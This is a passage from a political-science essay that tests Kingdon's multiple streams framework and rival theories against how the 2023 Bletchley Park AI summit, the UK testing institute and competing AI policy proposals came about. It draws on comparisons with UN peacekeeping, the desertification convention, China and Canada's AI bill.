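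Khanal and colleagues use Kingdon's vocabulary but challenge his assumption that the streams are independent. On their poster they conclude that this independence "is compromised", and in the 2026 article they argue that the companies can change how windows arise, whereas Kingdon thought that interest groups seldom open them. If a few companies could supply the problem, the proposal and the political support whenever they liked, this would be a rival to Kingdon's theory, because timing would explain little and researchers could predict policy from company preferences.

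Khanal and colleagues call the super policy entrepreneur an ideal type, a simplified model that real companies only approximate, and they accept that institutions and politics limit what companies can achieve. Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore that he had expected more clashes between companies and governments but had seen a "symbiosis", and that public backlash can still stop the companies. With these qualifications, the theory is a version of the multiple streams framework in which some entrepreneurs are exceptionally strong. Treating it as a rival theory would require evidence that policy windows open when companies want them to and stay closed when companies do not.

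The concept of Big Tech also fits 2023 imperfectly. Khanal and colleagues define it by ownership of digital platforms, but of the companies that went to Downing Street, only Google DeepMind belonged to a group that owned such platforms. OpenAI and Anthropic were specialised developers with powerful investors.

There is plenty of evidence that AI companies have access to governments, but it is easy to overrate. Axios' *New global order* (2026) describes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sitting among the leaders at the G7 summit in France in June 2026 and being treated as their peers. Their presence shows that governments consider them important, but governments might consider an opponent important as well as an adviser. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers found 27 patterns of corporate capture in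 news articles about large AI events. Such a list can show what kinds of influence to look for, but press coverage alone can rarely establish that a government would have decided differently without that influence.

### Experts who share a diagnosis

Officials who cannot judge a technical question tend to ask specialists. The political scientist Peter Haas wrote about "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what would help. If these experts advise several governments, officials in different countries may come to want similar policies without any bargaining. Norms can spread in a related way when campaigners, whom Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments that a practice is right and others follow. Tallberg and colleagues cite both lines of work and point to research that found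 similar ethical principles for AI in many countries.

In Britain, concern about catastrophic AI risk can be traced from researchers to officials. It had grown since about 2012, outside mainstream policy. In March 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth and the head of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk both signed the letter calling for a pause. Within months Sunak put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, so someone who shared the researchers' concern was directing public money. In his June speech Sunak appealed to warnings from "the very pioneers of AI". Before the summit, Britain also proposed that an international panel of academics summarise the evidence every year.

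But the experts did not agree. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day, and his article for the Blavatnik School of Government, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, describes three camps. Some participants feared human extinction. Others, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, saw relatively little danger. Martin's own camp regarded AI as a series of separate, manageable security problems. He compared the most extreme warnings to past talk of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", which had diverted effort from the data theft and software flaws that caused the actual harm. If officials heard three different views, shared expert beliefs cannot explain which one they adopted.

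Defenders of the epistemic community account can reply that it requires a common diagnosis only among the experts who have access to government. The dispute was also partly about priorities, and Martin thought that even the most optimistic participants would accept some monitoring of existential risk. But the explanation then also depends on who chose the experts with access. Sunak chose Hogarth and could have chosen one of the optimists. Unless the researchers persuaded him before he chose, his own aims explain the result at least as well as their beliefs do.

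### What each account expects in the record of 2023

A vague declaration combined with voluntary testing is compatible with all four accounts, so researchers cannot use the final texts to choose between them. Drafts, dates and changes of position are more useful. A researcher would want to know who used an idea first, who gave way in disagreements, and what officials expected to gain. The table lists findings that would support or count against each account.

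| Account | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State interests | Officials weigh gains in standing or trade before agreeing to the summit, and governments reject or weaken any clause that would constrain them | A major power accepts a costly duty without compensation, or British officials pursue the summit while expecting it to harm the country's position |
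| Securitisation | Leaders describe a threat, the intended audience accepts it, and a measure outside normal procedure follows | The measures come before the warnings, or officials adopt them through routine procedures and justify them on other grounds |
| Company influence | The definition of frontier risk and the testing plan appear in company proposals before government papers, and ministers give way when the two sides disagree | Officials had already settled on both before consulting the companies, or the companies accept major terms that they had opposed |
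| Expert communities and norms | Officials change their view of the danger after contact with researchers, and governments with closer contact change earlier | Leaders choose their position first and then recruit experts who support it, or governments without such contact adopt the same view just as early |

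## Whether theories built for one government hold among many

Theories of state interest come from the study of relations between states, whereas Kingdon developed his framework to explain a single government. In Washington, the president and Congress share an agenda, voters can remove them, and a law binds people who opposed it. There is no world government or electorate, and leaders of different countries have no common agenda. A policy window may open in London while leaders in Beijing have no interest in the issue, and a vote normally cannot oblige a state to accept a treaty it dislikes.

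To apply these theories internationally, some researchers treat an international body as if it were a government, with its own problems, proposals and politics. Others follow several levels of government at once and ask how events at one level affect the others. Most of the case studies below take the first approach. But the Bletchley Park summit had no permanent organisation behind it, so how several governments came to act together matters more for AI.

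### International counterparts for Kingdon's elements

Most of the proposed counterparts come from three studies of the UN. In *A Garbage Can Model of UN Peacekeeping*, a conference paper that preceded a 2007 journal article, Lipson (2004) examined how peacekeeping changed after the Cold War. Jakobsson (2021) interviewed 23 practitioners and five academics for *How Climate-Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010*. In *Institutional Adaptation in Slow Motion*, Laurens (2023) studied the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, a treaty on the degradation of dry land.

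Jakobsson replaces the national mood with a "public mood", meaning the values and concerns that the public, policymakers and organisations use to judge new problems and proposals. Lipson's equivalent is the optimism about the UN that prevailed in the Security Council until about 1993. Such moods may influence diplomats, but they lack the force of the national mood, which American politicians watch because voters can remove them. Nobody can vote out the Security Council. Optimism among diplomats may also simply reflect instructions from their capitals, in which case a researcher who cites it as a cause is citing a decision the governments had already made.

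Internationally, turnover can mean a change of national government or a new head of an international organisation. Neither affects international policy as much as a new American president affects American policy. A new prime minister changes one state's position, and a new UN secretary-general can make proposals to governments but cannot command them. National governments also change too often for turnover to explain much. If 28 governments changed hands every four years on average, seven would do so in a typical year, and a researcher could nearly always find one to credit for a policy change.

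The multiple streams framework fits international governance worst in its account of the decision-maker. In the framework, a leading politician takes up a proposal and looks for a majority, but a treaty changes only if its member states agree. Lipson therefore divides the politics stream into three levels: relations and ideas among states, politics inside each state, and the culture and rivalries of the international organisation's staff. Laurens uses a similar division and infers that political support should be harder to win internationally than at home, because a proposal has to suit prevailing norms as well as governments with different interests. Dividing the stream this way is realistic, but it also gives researchers many more places to look for favourable politics after the event.

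Laurens describes windows that come from outside a treaty, such as a global conference or a shift in international norms, and windows that come from the treaty system itself, such as a scheduled review or a conference of the parties (the regular meeting of a treaty's members). Kingdon also allowed for predictable windows, such as budget deadlines. But a conference held about every two years cannot by itself explain why a proposal succeeded at the twelfth meeting and not at the fourth. Laurens accepts that a conference is a lost opportunity if there is no recognised problem, no political support or no forum where advocates can make their case.

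Jakobsson also broadens what counts as the result of a policy window to include statements of intent, arguing that binding decisions are less common internationally and that Kingdon mainly wanted to explain how issues reach the agenda. In the case of climate migration, a UN report coined the term "environmental refugees" in 1985, but interest surged only in 2007. The result was one paragraph in the Cancún Adaptation Framework, a 2010 climate agreement, inviting states to improve their understanding of the subject and their cooperation on it.

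The paragraph contained no substantial commitments, but governments and organisations built on it. In 2015 the members of the UN climate convention asked a task force for recommendations on displacement, and some of its language reappeared in the UN's 2018 migration compact, which is also not binding. The case suggests that a declaration can keep a subject under discussion for years, but it does not show that a declaration leads to binding rules.

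Of the theory's concepts, the policy entrepreneur transfers best from one government to many. Kingdon thought their claim to a hearing could come from expertise, speaking for others or holding office. Scientists, campaigners and treaty staff can all have such a claim, but they need the trust of many governments at once. In the early years of the desertification convention, complaints about a lack of transparency made member states less receptive to proposals from its secretariat.

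### From the European Union to UN peacekeeping

The European Union is an intermediate case, because it can make binding law but has no single government. In *Ambiguity and Choice in European Public Policy*, Zahariadis (2007) used the three streams to explain how the EU sets its agenda and makes decisions. He concluded that political power is central in the EU even though its institutions have no hierarchy, and that expert communities play an important but limited role.

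In *Multiple streams in EU policy-making*, Ackrill and Kay studied the EU's 2005 sugar reform and made two changes to the framework. They interpreted ambiguity as institutional ambiguity, meaning roughly that several bodies have overlapping authority and it is unclear which has the final say. They also allowed for spillovers between policy fields. For example, a trade agreement that admitted cheap foreign sugar would put pressure on support for European farmers.

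Both changes suit AI, because ministries of trade, security and industry can all claim authority over it, and an advocate whom one ministry turns away can try another. But the EU is an easier test of the framework than an international summit. The European Commission can draft a law and member states can often pass it by qualified majority, while a summit can do neither.

UN peacekeeping is further from national politics. Between 1988 and 1995 the Security Council authorised 27 missions, compared with 13 in the previous 40 years, and personnel in the field rose from under 10,000 in 1988 to nearly 78,000 in 1994. Peacekeepers, who had mostly observed truces between states with the consent of both sides, now went into civil wars, monitored elections and supervised disarmament.

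The usual explanation is that the end of the Cold War made cooperation possible. Lipson objects that this does not explain why the Council chose peacekeeping, which it had considered unsuitable for such wars, over doing nothing or authorising a full military intervention. In Lipson's account, advocates attached an existing solution to a new problem. Many of the new tasks had precedents, some from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In 1978 the UN approved a plan to oversee Namibia's independence, but the conflict in neighbouring Angola and the wider Cold War stalled it for over a decade. Once the mission went ahead, it became a prototype for later ones.

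The advocates differed from mission to mission and included Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet government, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali and the parties to peace settlements. Lipson also argues that the UN is an organised anarchy like the universities in the original garbage can model. Some Security Council members rotate, departments have overlapping responsibilities, and even senior officials understand the procedures poorly. Boutros-Ghali recalled that when he took office, American diplomats understood how the UN worked far better than he did.

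Lipson also considers a rival explanation, that the United States wanted the UN to deal with conflicts it preferred to stay out of. If so, a study of individual missions should show that the United States was their main advocate. But this test could miss American influence, because the United States could let others propose missions and use its Security Council veto to block those it disliked. Lipson offers a first check of the theory's plausibility rather than detailed case histories, so the rival explanation remains possible.

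### How the desertification convention changed

Laurens has better evidence of how advocates work, drawn from 28 interviews, official documents and independent reports on the negotiations. The study follows two changes that the convention's members took almost two decades to adopt. One extended the convention's scope beyond drylands. Every country has degraded land, but drylands cover less than half of the world's land area and are mostly in Africa and Asia, so many rich countries considered the convention marginal and gave it little money.

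Luc Gnacadja, the convention's executive secretary, first considered amending the treaty. Delegates were afraid of opening "a can of worms", and at least two-thirds of the members would have had to ratify an amendment. Brazil insisted that the treaty was "not the land convention". Some African delegates feared losing funds to other regions, and the United States resisted new obligations. Gnacadja then borrowed an idea from the climate and biodiversity treaties and proposed a target of "zero net land degradation", under which countries would offset new damage by restoring land elsewhere.

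Gnacadja took the proposal to another venue, the Rio+20 conference on sustainable development in 2012. Some delegates disliked the words "zero net", so the aim became a "land degradation-neutral world", and in 2015 the UN included it in its Sustainable Development Goals. His successor, Monique Barbut, could then present the convention's own conference with a goal its members had already accepted elsewhere. The conference endorsed it, and by 2023, 129 countries had committed to setting targets.

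This is a clear case of venue shifting, which worked because the same governments sit in several bodies. One interviewee told Laurens that rejecting the goal would have amounted to a vote of no confidence in the convention.

Laurens sees support for Kingdon in Gnacadja's promotion of his solution outside the convention before bringing it back. But the events Laurens describes look more like ordinary problem-solving than a solution in search of a problem, because the problem came first. In 2005, UN inspectors had criticised the failure to see the treaty as one about land degradation, and Gnacadja took office with a mission to carry out their recommendations. He then looked for a response, found that the obvious one was impossible and tried another.

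The other change concerned scientific advice. The convention's science committee consisted of government representatives, and the inspectors noted that it did not always get the scientists it needed. Some delegates had wanted an independent body during the original negotiations, and Switzerland later proposed one, but neither attempt succeeded. Laurens suggests that Switzerland lacked the authority to succeed alone and did not persist. European research networks merged in 2005 to form DesertNet International, which had more credibility. In 2009, a consortium it co-chaired recommended an international scientific body, citing those that served other treaties. The convention's members later created a new institution for scientific advice.

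The earlier failures make this better evidence than a single success would be, but they do not isolate the scientists' effect, because the committee's members had also become more frustrated. The members had identified eleven indicators for measuring progress, but the conference adopted only two, and some thought it had chosen those because they were common rather than relevant.

### China and other autocracies

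China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and any broad agreement on frontier AI would probably need its consent. Researchers who apply the framework to China have to adapt it to autocracy as well as to relations between states. They can use the hypotheses of Herweg and colleagues, which also apply to the Gulf monarchies, to decide what to examine.

Herweg and colleagues supplement the national mood with a "selectorate's mood". The selectorate is the people whose support keeps the regime in power, and its mood is what the leader thinks they want. Public opinion still matters on issues that could threaten the regime. Changes of leader are rare but can open large windows, as they did for Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms in China and Gorbachev's in the Soviet Union. A new minister, senior party official or member of the leader's inner circle can also open a window.

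Herweg and colleagues expect that where the government censors the media, the people who persuade a leader that something is a problem will mostly be officials or advisers. Officials have reason to hide the regime's own failures, so Chinese officials could safely warn about the dangers of American AI models but might hesitate to report a failure in a Chinese programme.

Herweg and colleagues are most concerned about whether outsiders can find out what happened. A researcher who cannot see who advised the leader may be tempted to infer a policy window from the policy that followed, much as Albous and colleagues inferred weak politics in Bahrain.

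*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), a conference paper, applies a different theory to China, the advocacy coalition framework, in which groups with shared beliefs form alliances to shape policy in a field. It uses Chinese news coverage from 2013 to 2023 to trace who expressed which beliefs about AI policy. It finds that non-governmental groups, which include large technology companies, played an important role in forming the national AI plan before 2017, when the emphasis was on domestic growth. Central and local governments then became more active, and the dominant coalition's aim shifted from upgrading Chinese industry to leading global AI governance, in competition with the United States.

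If this is right, China had for years been developing reasons to take part in international discussions, and a British invitation in 2023 may have met an existing ambition. But news coverage is limited evidence for this, because Chinese media mostly print opinions that the authorities tolerate. Disagreements within the government may be missing, and an apparent change in companies' beliefs may be a change in what they could say publicly.

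### When several windows have to open together

Suppose an agreement on AI needs five states, and each has an open window one year in four. If the windows open independently, the chance that all five are open in the same year is 0.25 to the fifth power, or 1 in 1,024. If a single shock opens all five together, the chance is one in four. The shared shock makes agreement possible 256 times as often, even though each state is equally receptive in both cases.

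A mixture of the two gives a similar result. Suppose that a shared shock opens all five windows one year in ten. In other years they open independently, each with a chance of one in six, so each state's window is still open one year in four overall. All five are then open in 10.01% of years, almost always because of the shared shock. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend much more on how often a shock reaches every necessary state than on how receptive each state is by itself.

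Attention to AI in 2023 resembled the shared-shock case, because ChatGPT became known in many countries at about the same time. But a window also requires a leader who will support the proposal, and the timing of elections and rivalries differs between countries. The table adds this condition by assuming that a shock puts AI on all five governments' agendas one year in four, and that each leader then decides independently whether to accept a particular proposal.

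| Chance that each leader accepts | Calculation | Chance that all five agree in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 × 1⁵ | 1 in 4 |
| 80% | 0.25 × 0.8⁵ | About 1 in 12 |
| 50% | 0.25 × 0.5⁵ | 1 in 128 |
| 20% | 0.25 × 0.2⁵ | 1 in 12,500 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the same shock can produce a declaration but no treaty. Most leaders will accept a text that requires little of them. A binding limit on their own companies is much less attractive, and each leader's reluctance further reduces the chance that all of them will agree.

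Summits can help governments take up an issue at the same time. Officials in every invited country have to prepare a position by the summit date, even if their leaders would otherwise have turned to the subject a year later. The host can circulate a draft in advance, as Britain did in October 2023, and find out which words each government will accept. If governments promise to meet again, they set the next deadline before interest fades.

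A set date, however, coordinates governments' attention better than their willingness to act. The 2009 Copenhagen climate summit brought governments together but ended in disappointment. Rietig (2014) argues in *Reinforcement of multilevel governance dynamics* that states learned from the experience, and that this made progress possible at later conferences. In *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics*, Rietig (2021) modifies the multiple streams framework to account for how national, European and international policymaking depend on one another. On this view, even a failed summit can be useful if governments then act at home and return with more to offer.

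States can also avoid the need for simultaneous windows by joining an agreement one at a time. If windows open independently across years and states, it takes an average of 8.4 years for each of five states to have had at least one window, but 1,024 years for all five to have one in the same year. A treaty that stays open to new members needs only the shorter wait, provided that states do not withdraw when their windows close.

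Early members must also be willing to accept obligations before the others do. This is a serious obstacle with AI, because a government that restrains its own companies first may fear losing the lead to a rival. An agreement could delay its obligations until all the necessary states have joined, but the first to sign would then have to maintain domestic support for it for years.

### Whether anything is left of the theory

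A sceptic could say that only a metaphor remains once an atmosphere among diplomats replaces the national mood, a declaration replaces a law, and any conference can serve as a window. Even Lipson, who uses the framework, finds the window metaphor vague. It could mean that windows open within a stream, that advocates join the streams first and then push them through a window, or that a window is just the period in which the joining happens. These versions imply different causes. Lipson could not assign the end of the Cold War, an obvious window, to either the problem stream or the politics stream, and concluded that it belonged to both.

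Herweg and colleagues answer a similar objection about autocracies by citing the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, who argued that a concept has to become more abstract to cover more cases. They think the framework's basic assumptions still hold, because autocrats also lack time, face ambiguous issues and need to build support. The same is true of leaders at a summit. This argument defends those assumptions well but adds little to the framework's explanatory power, since hardly any outcome would contradict the idea that busy leaders act when the timing is right.

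The substitutions do less harm if researchers make them before they know the result. For an AI agreement, they would have to decide which states are necessary, what would show that a window was open in each, and whether a declaration counts as success. Lipson, Jakobsson and Laurens, like most users of the framework, started instead from changes that had already happened.

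## Who joined AI risk to proposals and politics in 2023

Cairney (2018) reviews research on Kingdon's framework in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* and identifies the habits as telling a persuasive story about a problem, having a feasible proposal ready before leaders turn to that problem, and using a policy window or helping to create one.

Evidence alone seldom makes the story persuasive. Tobacco campaigners, for example, combined research on smoking with emotional appeals about children and estimates of the cost to the economy. Cairney thinks advocates should first persuade officials to accept their view of the problem, because officials who accept it will then ask for evidence.

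Developing a feasible proposal can take decades, but advocates can save time by borrowing a design already in use elsewhere. Kingdon compared advocates in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney found that advocates in smaller settings can have more control, like Poseidon moving the sea. For instance, a mayor of London could both argue for a congestion charge and decide whether to introduce it.

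### Who made AI a problem

Campaigners issued two well-known warnings in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter in March also demanded a six-month pause, which gave anyone who rejected the pause a reason not to sign. The Center for AI Safety's statement in May proposed no measures, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside scientists such as Bengio and Hinton without accepting any limit on their companies. The statement's comparison of AI risk with pandemics probably also helped, because politicians had just been through one.

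By the time Sunak announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Stuart Russell kept up the pressure before the summit, arguing in speeches and interviews that people were about to create something cleverer than themselves, according to the Blavatnik School of Government article. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on AI as an existential threat, and later presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution. Hassabis may well believe both, but Cairney would expect this change of emphasis from an advocate who adapts to the audience.

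The published texts show who gave which warning. The claim that these warnings influenced Sunak relies on journalists' interviews, such as those TIME used for its account of the Downing Street meeting in May. Nobody has published the government's internal papers.

### Who supplied the proposals

At least five proposals were in circulation by the autumn.

- *A pause.* This was the main demand of the March letter.
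- *Licensing.* Companies would need government permission to work on advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt this, as Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also recommended it, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".
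- *A global agency.* In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with powers to inspect the most advanced projects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of a similar body in June, but said only member states could create it.
- *A science panel.* The British government proposed that experts regularly summarise the evidence on AI. The model was the UN's climate panel, according to Quartz.
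- *State testing.* Officials would examine new models for dangerous capabilities. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the British taskforce in the spring of 2023.

The taskforce is the clearest example of a solution that came before its problem. It began as a growth programme, and its design came from the vaccine unit.

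### Who had the power to act

Sunak was the political entrepreneur because, as prime minister, he could adopt proposals. His adviser on AI, Henry de Zoete, led the work on both the summit and the testing institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, a biographical page that may overstate his role. Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator at the G7, were Sunak's envoys to other governments and companies. Ian Hogarth ran the taskforce and recruited its researchers.

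Sunak publicly coupled AI risk to a policy proposal in a speech on 26 October. The Spectator Australia's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) describes his warning that humanity might lose control to a "superintelligence", with extinction as a possible result. He argued that only nation states could keep people safe, and announced the institute as part of the answer. Researchers often have to assume that somebody made such a link, but here a leader made it in one speech. The speech is evidence of how Sunak justified the institute, but since the taskforce had existed for months, he may have been explaining a decision that his team had already made for other reasons.

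The same few people in Downing Street described the danger, designed the response and helped decide whom to invite to Bletchley Park, which puts them closer to Poseidon than to the surfers. If so, the three streams in Britain were not very independent, and the case has the same weakness as the Gulf strategies, in which one plan supplied the problem, the proposal and the political support.

### Why governments adopted two proposals and not two others

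The table compares four of the proposals by the tests Kingdon thought ideas must pass. Everything in the table except the results is an inference from the public record.

| Proposal | Technical feasibility | Main cost | Acceptability | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | A team existed, but its methods were new | £100 million of public money at first | Support from leading companies and several governments | Britain made the taskforce permanent |
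| Science report | High, with the climate panel as a model | Small, with no duties for anyone | Agreed by the countries at Bletchley | Work began with Bengio as chair |
| Pause | Easy to start but hard to verify | Delay for companies, and fear of helping rivals | Many signatories but no government sponsor | Not adopted |
| Global agency | A nuclear model existed, but not the inspection methods for AI | Some loss of control by states and companies | Supporters at OpenAI and the UN, but no treaty negotiations | Not adopted |

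Acceptability fits the results best. On the day the institute opened, the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included praise from executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Inflection. The United States and Singapore agreed to work with the institute, while Germany said only that it was taking notice and would explore cooperation. The press release is good evidence that these companies were willing to support the idea in public, though such releases leave out critics.

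AI companies had little to fear from the institute, because it could test a model but could not stop a company from releasing it. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute still has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train the top models. The institute, which the government has since renamed the AI Security Institute, says its tests are not "government safety certificates".

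Technical feasibility explains less, because Sunak adopted the proposal before anyone had fully worked it out. When he announced in June that companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to establish what this meant, as TIME reports. They did not know whether they would receive the models themselves, run them on secure government computers, or get a link to a company's server. The institute later called evaluation "a new science".

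This conflicts with a strict reading of Kingdon, who thought a proposal must be discussed at length before the window opens. Cairney's review allows for it, since policymakers often choose vague solutions during a window. British governments, for example, enthusiastically promised to shift public services towards preventing problems but barely discussed how. On that view, an advocate needs a proposal that sounds workable, and the practical difficulties come later.

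Borrowing a familiar design did not guarantee success either. The climate panel and the atomic energy agency were both well-known models, but only the first led to anything at Bletchley, and governments adopted a reduced version of it. The countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report (Seger, 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*), although Quartz described the result as a global expert panel. A government that signs up to a report can ignore its findings more easily than it could ignore inspectors with a legal right of entry.

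Public spending was evidently not the main obstacle. The government's announcement of the institute also mentions a £300 million network of research computers, three times the taskforce's initial funding. The main obstacle was more likely the cost to companies. A pause would have undermined Sunak's strategy, which the New Statesman described as using light regulation and public investment to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies.

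We can't tell these explanations apart from four cases, because the successful proposals were more acceptable and also needed less agreement. Britain could create an institute by itself, whereas a global agency would have required a treaty. A fifth case helps because the British government had a parliamentary majority and did not need other countries' consent. In August 2023 a House of Commons committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. But according to Seger, the speech made only a minor reference to AI.

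Being able to act alone was not enough. The simplest explanation for all five results is that Sunak accepted measures that left companies free and declined those that would have bound them. This is not circular, because his government had set out its approach before any of these decisions. Its March 2023 white paper, Seger records, gave regulators principles to apply without a new law. On this explanation, however, one leader's preference mattered more than the long selection of ideas among specialists.

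### The dispute over money and access

Some critics thought that wealthy donors had given one group of advocates an unfair advantage. Bordelon's article was about Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people worried about human extinction.

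Bordelon drew on documents and interviews. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy also gave a total of $97 million in 2019 and 2021 to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 to RAND for work on AI and biosecurity. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement a few months later.

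Critics objected to the focus on AI risk and to who might benefit from the proposals. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that a licensing system would protect the few companies able to comply with it. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Others disliked that outsiders could not easily see who was paying. On 19 April, a RAND researcher emailed a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

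The organisations rejected the accusation. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it funded many people who did not share its concerns, and that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most. Horizon's director said the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. RAND said the researcher's document was confidential because it was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevented donors from influencing its conclusions. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

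Much of the money came before ChatGPT's release. The donors had paid for expertise and proposals years before most legislators wanted them, which fits Cairney's second habit well. But the people they supported did not act as a bloc. Matheny, who sat on an Anthropic trust, recommended licensing, while an Anthropic co-founder opposed it. Congress did not enact licensing that year. The reporting is therefore strong evidence that the network had access to politicians, plausible evidence that it influenced how they saw the problem, and weak evidence that it determined what they did.

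The disagreement is also about whether attention to one danger reduces attention to others. A RAND spokesman said that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy at the White House, disagreed. He said many people in Washington believed that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". If windows are as brief as Kingdon thought, Venkatasubramanian has the stronger argument, because the advocates who are ready first gain at the expense of those who are not.

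Journalists made similar claims about Britain. Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak’s AI plans* appeared in September 2023, and Bordelon wrote a month later that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The campaign group The Citizens examined the backgrounds of the taskforce's members and, in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), alleged conflicts of interest with large technology companies and named effective altruism as a further concern. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) brought the charges to a wider readership two days before the summit.

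Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic, and The Star reports that he sold investments to avoid a conflict of interest. But members' backgrounds cannot show that the taskforce reached a different decision because of them. Critics would need a case in which a member with such ties changed the government's mind, and the theory of company influence requires the same evidence. The argument has continued since. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects that effective altruism and related schools of thought receive "outsized resources".

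### Who had a part in the British consultation

Money was only one way to gain a hearing. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey compare AI policy in Britain and Canada to theatre, where those who set the scene also decide which parts are available. An academic may appear as a paid consultant or as a "good academic" who offers independent evidence. The most influential part is the "policy operator", who uses public visibility to promote an agenda and closely resembles Kingdon's policy entrepreneur. The article is testimony from Powell and McKelvey's own experience as participants, and neither was invited to Bletchley Park.

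In their account, British discussion of AI moved from ethics in the mid-2010s to risk and safety by 2023. One of them had worked on JUST AI, a project at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation. The project supported artists and researchers who studied racial justice, the environmental costs of AI, and disabled people's rights to use or refuse it. It deliberately worked slowly, and its subjects did not match what officials wanted to discuss. A year after it closed, environmental costs had become a policy subject, but the right to refuse AI remained marginal.

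The summit was by invitation only, and Powell and McKelvey say that very few of Britain's civil society groups were invited. Many of the others took part in the AI Fringe, a parallel series of events that a consultancy organised. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, Gill also mentions criticism of the "narrow cast list" but gives Sunak credit for attempting to lead. The government said in its announcement that "a number of civil society leaders" joined the talks on the second day, which is consistent with both complaints.

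The government's earlier advisers also lost their role. The AI Council, a committee of independent experts that had advised the government since 2019, last met on 21 June, two weeks after Sunak announced the summit. The timing is consistent with a shift from a council that promoted the use of AI to a taskforce that tested its dangers, but does not prove that the taskforce replaced the council.

It is hard to say whether the guest list influenced the agenda or only reflected it. If Sunak had already chosen frontier risk as the subject, he would naturally have invited people who worked on it, and a wider list might have changed little. The exclusion would matter more if officials were still undecided about the agenda when they drew up the list.

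### The advocates who failed

An account that covers only successful people can't show whether what they did helped them succeed. Suppose 100 advocates approach a government, and 80 of them have all three of Cairney's habits. Five advocates succeed, four of whom have the habits. A researcher who interviews only those five will find that 80% of them had the habits and may conclude that this is why they succeeded. But 4 of the 80 advocates with the habits succeeded, as did 1 of the other 20, which is 5% of each group, so the habits made no difference.

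Cairney's review is open to this objection because it draws its lessons mainly from entrepreneurs who succeeded. Researchers seldom study those who failed, who leave fewer records and whose proposals often have no name. If a policy entrepreneur is also defined as someone with the skill and luck to exploit an opportunity, then nobody who fails counts as one, and their failures cannot be evidence against the theory.

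The events of 2023 are useful here because some of the failures are well documented. The Future of Life Institute told a vivid story, had a proposal short enough for a headline, and published it when attention to AI was rising fast. As far as an outsider can judge, it had all three habits, but no government adopted the pause it proposed. Its campaign may still have helped the testing institute by making politicians more worried, so advocates may succeed in defining a problem while someone else's proposal is adopted.

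Canada is an even closer comparison. Its government introduced an AI bill in 2022, but the bill attracted little public attention until Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause. He and much of the country's AI establishment then signed another letter urging Parliament to pass the bill quickly. When the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, appeared before a parliamentary committee, he cited Bengio's warning and said the government had held more than 300 meetings on the bill. Most of these meetings turned out to have been with industry, after the bill was published.

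Bengio had a persuasive story, a proposal already in Parliament and a minister who supported it. But by the end of 2024, Powell and McKelvey thought the bill was "dead in the water" and likely to lapse with the Parliament. Over the same period, Bengio was chairing the international science report that governments had agreed to at Bletchley. His skill as an advocate can hardly explain both results. Unlike the report, the bill needed Parliament's votes and would have put legal duties on companies.

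## Which account best explains the Bletchley summit

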